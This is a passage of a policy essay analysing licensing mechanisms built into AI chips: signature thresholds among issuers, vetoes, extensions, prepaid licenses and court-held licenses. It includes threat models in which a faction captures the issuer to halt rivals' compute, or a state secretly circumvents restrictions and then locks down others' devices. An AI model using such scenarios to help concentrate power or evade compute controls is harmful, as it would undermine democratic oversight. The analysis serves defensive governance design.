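The critics disagree more about how long this power would last than about whether it exists. Vipra argues that restrictions encourage China to develop its own chips, and Kellerman argues that the US would lose its leverage if China succeeded. Each refusal would also give other buyers a reason to switch suppliers, but switching takes years. Kellerman reports that the European Union wants to raise its share of world chip manufacturing from 10% to 20% by 2030 and is on course for only 11.7%. An exporting state could therefore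 threaten to refuse renewals for much of a decade before its customers had alternatives, and it might be most tempted to do so just before those alternatives became available.

Aarne and Petrie discuss using leverage between states deliberately, through a mutual veto in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing by withholding licenses. They would not expect anyone to use it regularly. It would let states that were behind in AI bargain with the leaders to slow down or share their technology. A mutual veto answers the complaint that all the power goes to one country, but only if every bloc can stop the others' chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc built the processor that checks another's licenses, it might hide flaws in the processor that would let it restrict the other bloc's chips in unexpected ways.

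They also see a legitimate need to refuse renewals for particular chips, such as those a state claims to have lost in transit. If everyone could verify that the missing chips would get no more licenses, the state's rivals would have less to fear. An issuer that had to renew either every chip's license or none could not offer this reassurance.

### A faction that controls the issuer

In the cases so far, the issuer wants something from the owner. A faction that seized control of the issuer might only want its rivals' chips to stop. The faction could be a group of officials, a company's leadership, or a few people with access to the signing system. It would keep renewing its own licenses and let its rivals' licenses lapse.

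Such a faction might need very few people, because software would approve nearly all renewals and whoever controls the list of approved owners controls who gets them. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. One worry about AI is that a small group with highly capable systems could stage a coup with far fewer people, and would be more likely to succeed if nobody else could use comparable systems to detect or resist it.

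What the chips do after a lapse matters more here than in a dispute with a single company. If a faction owns a share s of all licensed computing power and everyone else's chips fall to a fraction f of their normal speed, the faction's share of what still runs is:

s / (s + (1 − s) × f)

The faction's share of computing power would rise from 5% to 100% if the other chips halted, to 84% if they slowed to 1% speed, and to 34% if they slowed to 10%. A 10% throttle gives a single company little protection from pressure, but it would leave the faction's rivals with almost twice the faction's computing power if they could combine theirs. With logging only, the faction's share would stay at 5%. In restricted mode, its rivals could go on using approved models, but only the faction could train large new ones.

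Chips without the license check would also limit what the faction could gain. Suppose the faction held 5 of 100 units of computing power, and its rivals held 40 in older chips without the check and 55 in licensed chips. If all 55 halted, the faction's share would rise from 5% to 11%, or 5 of the remaining 45 units. The faction would gain more from capturing the issuer as the older chips wore out, which is also when the licensing scheme would be most effective against smugglers.

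The delay before chips stop gives owners time to act against the faction. Owners watching for a missed renewal would notice the first one within a day, and with eight days of running time left, they could alert courts, legislators or the army while their chips still worked. With one-day licenses and no reserve, the faction might win before anyone had established that the outage was deliberate. If an issuer shortened licenses to prepare for an AI emergency, anyone who captured the issuer could also shut down chips sooner.

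A signer need not control the whole issuer to do similar damage. In the simplest international arrangement for flexHEG devices, all the major states must sign each firmware update. Aarne and Petrie warn of the following sequence:

1. One state secretly finds a way around the restrictions on its own chips.
2. It refuses to sign the next update.
3. The other states' firmware expires, and their devices lock down.
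4. The state that refused has the only large supply of working AI chips.

If firmware expires after three months, the third step could take up to that long. For much of that time, the refusal might look like an ordinary disagreement about the next set of rules. The state could make plausible demands and reject every compromise.

This possibility weakens the case for halting under Aarne and Petrie's own model of whether states would keep to an agreement. If shutting down its rivals' chips raised the first defector's chance of winning the race to 95%, above the 74% threshold in their example, defecting would be worth about 1.28, compared with 1 for cooperating. The 95% is only an illustration, and a state that had lost its AI chips might respond with other weapons. But the lockdown makes a way around the hardware much more valuable, because the state that finds one can disable everyone else's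 chips as well as free its own.

Aarne and Petrie consider letting some of the signers extend the life of the old firmware, so that one signer could not make it expire by refusing. But if there were only three signers and an extension needed two of them, any two could still threaten the third.

### Whether governments have this power already

Defenders of licensing can reply that governments already control who gets AI chips. The US government decides which countries may buy them, and in 2020 it cut Huawei off from chips made abroad with American software or technology. It can also order a domestic company to switch off its machines, as the June directive in effect did with two models.

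Licenses would add more to a government's power over chips abroad than over chips at home. A government can already send police to a data center on its own territory, so a license there mainly makes the shutdown faster and quieter. It cannot send police to a data center in another country, and export controls only let it block future shipments. Refusing renewals would let it stop machines that a foreign hospital or ministry already depends on.

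Aarne and Petrie think governments are unlikely to adopt anything like flexHEG unless they come to see some AI as about as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and that governments with this view would impose some kind of oversight anyway. They argue that checks built into the chip could then be more private and transparent than the alternatives, and that several states could share control of them.

The argument depends on licenses replacing more intrusive controls instead of being added to them. Castro observes that RAND meant its mechanisms to complement export controls, not replace them. Some buyers could still gain, because a company that US rules bar from buying advanced chips would probably rather have a chip that somebody could later stop than no chip. A company that can buy unrestricted chips today would only lose. Castro adds that American chipmakers would lose too, because the mechanism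 would raise their costs and give customers nothing they want.

Vipra objects that technical verification cannot create trust between states that have none. If the United States imposed the controls alone, other countries could not rule out that it was also making chips without them or keeping a backdoor. This is a strong objection to a scheme run by one country. Aarne and Petrie propose that rival states inspect chip production together. That would answer part of the objection, but the states would have to trust one another enough to set up the inspections.

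To keep such a system from spreading to other uses, Aarne and Petrie would put the mechanism only in specialized AI chips, never in personal devices, and have states commit in national law, or even in their constitutions, to using it only against threats to international security. Legal limits would help against an agency that obeys the courts, but would do little against a faction that had already decided to break the law or a foreign government that the chip's owner could not sue.

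RAND's other proposal is to limit, in hardware, how many chips can be connected to one another. Castro considers this much less controversial than licensing. If the limit is permanent, the owner never needs a renewal, so nobody can threaten to refuse one. But nobody could stop a stolen chip from working either, and an owner barred from building large clusters could not get permission later.

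## Dividing and limiting the power to refuse

A faction that captures the only issuer can stop any licensed chip. If several issuers share the power to license, the number it must capture depends on how many signatures a license needs. Requiring fewer signatures makes it harder for a faction to stop chips, but easier for somebody to get a dangerous training run approved.

### How many issuers can grant or block a license

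Suppose n issuers each hold a signing key, and a chip accepts any license that at least k of them have signed. If b issuers refuse, the remaining n − b can grant a license only if n − b is at least k. So the smallest group that can block a license has n − k + 1 members.

The two group sizes always add up to n + 1, so making licenses harder to block makes them easier to grant, as the table shows for five issuers. The last two columns assume that each issuer, independently of the others, refuses an honest owner one time in 20 and approves a dangerous run one time in 20.

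| Signatures required (k) | Issuers needed to grant | Issuers needed to block | Chance of refusing an honest owner | Chance of approving a dangerous run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 23% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 23% | 1 in 3.2 million |

If a license needs a signature from only one of five issuers, an honest owner who is wrongly refused can turn to the other four, but a single careless or corrupt issuer can license a dangerous run. If all five must sign, a dangerous run is very unlikely to be licensed, but any one issuer can shut down a hospital's cloud provider. Requiring three signatures makes both wrongful refusals and dangerous approvals less likely than relying on a single issuer that makes each mistake 5% of the time. The advantage shrinks if the issuers tend to make the same mistakes, as close allies might if they relied on the same intelligence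 report.

If a license requires signatures from k of n issuers, c captured issuers cannot approve a dangerous run by themselves as long as k is greater than c. They also cannot block an honest owner by refusing to sign as long as n − k is at least c. The smallest arrangement that meets both conditions has 2c + 1 issuers and requires c + 1 signatures, which is three of five for two captured issuers and four of seven for three.

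In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body of cryptographers, had to void its online election because one of three trustees lost his part of the key needed to decrypt the votes, according to *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association had set k equal to n, requiring all three parts, so that no two trustees could collude, according to its announcement, reproduced in *When your security is too secure*. It then decided to require only two of the three parts, as Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reports. Losing one part will no longer void an election, but two trustees will be able to collude. This is only an analogy for chip licensing, since the keys decrypted votes and did not sign licenses, but the people involved understood the risk unusually well.

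### How a chip would count signatures

Petrie and Aarne give a short program for checking k-of-n approval of firmware updates, and the same steps would work for licenses:

1. The chip checks that each signer is on its list of authorized signers.
2. It ignores a second signature from the same signer.
3. It verifies each remaining signature with that signer's public key.
4. It accepts the message once it has counted k valid signatures.

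Requiring signatures from several issuers is easy in firmware, but in the 2025 hardware design, every security block would have to hold several public keys and check several signatures. Petrie recommends requiring a quorum so that a thief with one key cannot sign licenses, but leaves approval by several independent parties to future work. The issuers could hold shares of a single key and jointly produce one signature, so that each block needs only one public key. A designer should not assign some blocks to each issuer, because every issuer would then have a veto.

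*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates shared cryptographic control of training runs as speculative and notes that nobody has built a prototype. Its open questions include who would choose the signers, how much delay the approvals would add, and what should happen when a signer does not respond. The last question matters most when every signature is required, because a signer that is offline then has the same effect as one that refuses.

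### Separate thresholds for ordinary and frontier-scale use

The trade-off is easier to accept if different kinds of work need different numbers of signatures, because wrongful refusals do the most harm to ordinary work, such as serving customers, and the most harmful wrongful approvals are those that permit very large training runs.

If any two of five issuers could license a chip to work in clusters of up to 1,000 chips, and larger clusters needed four signatures, an owner's ordinary work would stop only if four issuers refused. Two corrupt issuers could not do much to help someone train a frontier model quickly, because a run of 10^26 operations on 1,000 chips would take about eight years.

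Two issuers could still license a smuggler's chips for ordinary use, and any two could block a legitimate frontier run. The arrangement also depends on owners being unable to join small clusters into large ones, which decentralized training makes harder to guarantee. If two issuers licensed 100,000 chips as 100 separate clusters, the other three would need to find out in time to investigate.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a more permissive rule, under which a license from any one of several major states would be enough, so disabling a device would require all of them to agree. But one friendly government could supply a smuggler with licenses indefinitely, so this rule would do little to enforce one country's export controls. Petrie and colleagues also describe requiring licenses only for very large runs, or requiring approval for each such run. If ordinary work needed no license, nobody could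 threaten it by refusing a renewal, but stolen chips could do that work too.

The threshold could also be higher for starting work than for continuing it. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose this for AI agents already in use, where the people an agent affects decide whether it keeps running. Supporters and objectors each commit some of a special currency. Each side's strength is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, so many small contributions count for more than one large one. In their example, five supporters who give 4 units each have a strength of (5 × 2)² = 100, while one objector who gives 36 has a strength of 36. The agent needs a larger margin of support to start than to continue, so that small shifts in opinion don't keep switching it on and off. The outcome sets a compute budget, which the agent's chips receive as a signed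 license.

An issuer group could use the two thresholds without the currency. If a new license needed four of five signatures and a renewal only two, two hostile issuers could block a new data center but could not stop an existing one. But two issuers could also keep a dangerous run going after the other three saw evidence that it should stop. Chandra and colleagues limit their mechanism to agents whose effects are reversible, and they add an outside safety certificate that overrides any amount of support. For chips, whoever issued that certificate would have a veto.

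### Letting a smaller group extend a license

The most detailed analysis of extensions concerns updates to the rules on flexHEG devices, not usage licenses. In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, the approvers are major states or blocs, and all of them must sign each update so that no group can impose rules that serve only its own interests. But if the approvers cannot agree on a new update before the old one expires, every device locks down.

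Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the approvers extend the current update without changing it. They also suggest that changing the whole system could require a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a setting within a fixed range. For example, a small group might be able to set the length of a usage license between 3 and 14 days, but not decide who issues the licenses.

If an extension needs e signatures from n approvers, any n − e + 1 of them can prevent it. They can wait until the update is about to expire, then demand a concession from the others in return for their signatures. An approver with many older chips that lack the mechanism would be in the best position to do this, because it would lose least in a lockdown. If one signature is enough for an extension, the devices would lock down only if all the approvers refused, so none of them could force a concession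 from the others this way.

But a low threshold lets an approver extend the old rules in secret:

1. New evidence of danger persuades all the approvers to sign a stricter update.
2. One approver also signs an extension of the old update and tells nobody.
3. It loads the extension onto devices in some of its own data centers.
4. Everyone else's devices follow the stricter rules, while those devices go on following the old ones.

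The devices running on the extension cannot detect that a newer update exists. Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies, which the approvers could combine.

The simplest safeguard is to require more signatures for an extension, so that more approvers would have to take part in the deception. This brings back the hostage problem, because fewer refusals could then cause a lockdown.

Devices could also attest to the version they are running and refuse to return to an old version after installing a new one. This works for devices that inspectors know about, but a state could keep some devices on the old rules and claim they were lost.

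The third remedy is to keep each approver's signing key inside a flexHEG processor that numbers every signature and will not sign two updates or extensions that conflict. This would prevent secret extensions without making hostage-taking easier. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. One difficulty is that approvers need backups of their keys. If two processors held the same key but did not share a record of their signatures, an approver could sign the new update with one and the secret extension with the other.

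The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) considers an alternative to forced updates, in which up-to-date devices would refuse to work with outdated ones and might refuse to send them frontier models. No chip would lock down because a negotiation failed, so nobody could use the threat of a lockdown as leverage. But the report doubts that this would give owners enough reason to update, and a state with a large enough cluster of outdated devices might not need anyone else's.

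For usage licenses, a short extension might be the most useful of these ideas. Suppose three of five issuers must sign a new license, but any two can extend an old one once, for up to 30 days. An owner refused by three issuers would then have up to a month to contest the decision. The extension would have to be limited to one use, because otherwise the same two issuers could keep repeating it and the owner would never again need a third signature. It would also need a limit on cluster size, because an owner with 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 30 days.

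### The case for giving every major party a veto

Some researchers think a veto could be an advantage, at least for the development of new AI systems. Aarne and Petrie set out the argument that AI development could affect everyone, and perhaps threaten humanity's survival, so it should go ahead only if all the major parties consent. A veto would also give states that were behind in AI the same kind of bargaining power as the mutual veto on computing. Earlier proposals, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons, would let a large training run begin only after every required party had signed.

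A veto may also be needed to get major states to join, because under a k-of-n rule the other states could combine to pass rules against one of them. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that slows a type of chip used mainly in one country, perhaps to force that country to share its technology. They expect each major state to demand enough votes to block new rules. They put this at n − k votes, but blocking takes n − k + 1. If three of five signatures are required and two are withheld, the other three are still enough to pass a rule.

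The main argument against a veto depends on whether a signature restricts computation or permits it. If every approver must sign a new restriction, the approver most willing to accept risk decides how strict the rules are. Aarne and Petrie expect that a larger group would usually include someone with a higher tolerance for risk and would take longer to agree. Signatures on usage licenses permit computation, so if every issuer must sign, the most cautious or most hostile issuer decides what can run.

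A veto on new restrictions therefore protects chip owners, but a veto on renewals lets any single issuer block their licenses, which is a good reason to treat the two separately. Each state could have a veto over new rules and frontier-scale runs, while an ordinary license could be renewed with two or three signatures. Smaller states could share one vote as a bloc, as Aarne and Petrie suggest.

States might give up their vetoes if losing a vote harmed them less. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state that rejected a new rule could fall back on the baseline ruleset, although the baseline would not allow frontier research. A state might also accept majority decisions if it could not tell whether it would more often be part of the majority or targeted by it.

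### Limits that do not depend on a vote

No voting rule protects chip owners if a faction captures enough issuers, so other limits on the power to refuse matter too. If an issuer ignores the law, those limits are much more likely to hold when the owner needs nothing from it during the dispute.

An issuer cannot take back a license it has signed, so licenses signed in advance stay valid until they run out. They also lengthen the delay between a refusal and the chips stopping. If an owner had 100,000 chips and 90 days of these licenses for unlimited use, the chips could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations after a refusal. If the licenses covered only clusters of up to 1,000 chips, the owner could still serve customers for 90 days, but each cluster could complete only about 3% of a 10^26-operation run. The chips would need to accept licenses signed in advance, which the main version of Petrie's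 hardware design does not allow.

A guaranteed restricted mode needs no signature, so it lasts as long as the chip does. But it would be of little use to an owner whose business is training large models.

Rules that apply equally to all owners last only if the chip enforces them. Petrie and colleagues note that whoever sets a common ruleset cannot easily use it against a particular owner, whereas a license lets the issuer decide case by case. A designer could make licenses more like common rules by having the issuer sign one message that allows every chip to run until a certain date. The issuer could then stop an opponent's chips only by stopping everyone's, including its own. But stolen and smuggled chips would also keep working, which defeats the most common reason for licensing chips. A legal duty to treat owners equally would avoid this problem, but it would not restrain an issuer that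 ignored the law.

Aarne and Petrie also consider hardware limits on future rules. They think it would be hard to write a precise rule against favoring particular states. A ratchet, which allows rules only to become looser, is more feasible and would bind even a lawless issuer. But it would also prevent a lawful issuer from tightening the rules in response to a newly discovered danger.

Court review is not enough by itself, because a ruling cannot restart the chips if the issuers ignore it. The issuers could deposit 90 days of signed licenses with the court in advance. If the court found a refusal unlawful, it could give the owner those licenses without anyone's cooperation. An issuer willing to break the law could stop making deposits, but the court would notice the first missed deposit and would still have almost 90 days of licenses to hand out. The court would in effect become another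 issuer, so its store of licenses would need the same protection as a signing key.

Requiring issuers to publish refusals with reasons also fails if an issuer ignores the law, because it can leave a request unanswered. Owners could publish their own requests, with the time they sent them. If issuers normally published every license they granted, anyone could see which requests had gone unanswered. This could help persuade other issuers, legislators or foreign governments to act, although it would not itself restart a chip.

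An issuer can keep some licenses secret, such as those for its allies, so there is only partial proof of which licenses were issued. If the signing device numbered its licenses in sequence, gaps in the published numbers would show how many had been signed in secret, though not who had received them. This could expose a faction that was renewing its own licenses while refusing everyone else's. The faction could avoid leaving gaps only by tampering with the device or by signing with another copy of the key.

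*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry and colleagues, recommends legal safeguards for any control on computing, including limits on which controls a regulator may use and what information it may demand, court review, public reports, internal inspectors and whistleblower protection. Most of these work only if the regulator broadly obeys the law. Whistleblowers could help even if it did not, because an employee who saw the issuer withholding licenses for political reasons could tell the owner while the chips were still running.

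### Two captured issuers and a political opponent

Suppose a faction controls two of five issuers and wants to stop a data center that a political opponent relies on. The chips there renew their nine-day licenses every day. The table shows what the two issuers could do under different rules.

| Signatures required | Can they stop the data center? | Can they license a dangerous run? |
|---|---|---|
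| Any one | No | Yes |
| Any three | No | No |
| All five | Yes, within nine days | No |
| Two for ordinary use, four for frontier-scale runs | They can block a frontier-scale run but not ordinary work | No, unless the owner can join small clusters |
| Four for a new license, two for a renewal | No, but they can keep it from adding chips | They cannot start one, but can keep one going |

Requiring any three signatures is the only one of these rules that completely prevents both abuses, but all three of the other issuers now have to sign every license. If each was offline one day in a hundred, at least one would be missing on about 11 days a year. Brief absences would do no harm, since the chips can go eight days without a renewal. But the faction could stop the data center by capturing one more issuer, or by using a cyberattack to keep one offline for more than eight days.

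If all five signatures were required, the data center would depend on the other limits. With an election 60 days away, 90 days of prepaid licenses would keep it running until after the vote. Restricted mode would keep approved models available but might not cover a model the opponent had just trained. A court order would help only if the two issuers obeyed it or the court could issue licenses itself.

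The location of the issuers matters as much as their number. Five offices of one government may have separate keys, but a coup could capture all of them in a day. Under a three-of-five rule, no country should have more than two issuers on its territory, because any three can grant or block licenses.

The three honest issuers would also want to replace the two captured ones. Petrie and Aarne note that a firmware update could change who may sign and how many signatures are needed, but that update needs approval too. If approval takes four of the five issuers, the captured two can block their own removal. If it takes three, the honest issuers can remove them, but a faction that captured three issuers could remove the other two and make its control permanent. In Petrie's hardware design, which wires the public keys into the chip, nobody could replace an issuer. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*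 includes the consequences of allowing changes to the voters among its open research questions.
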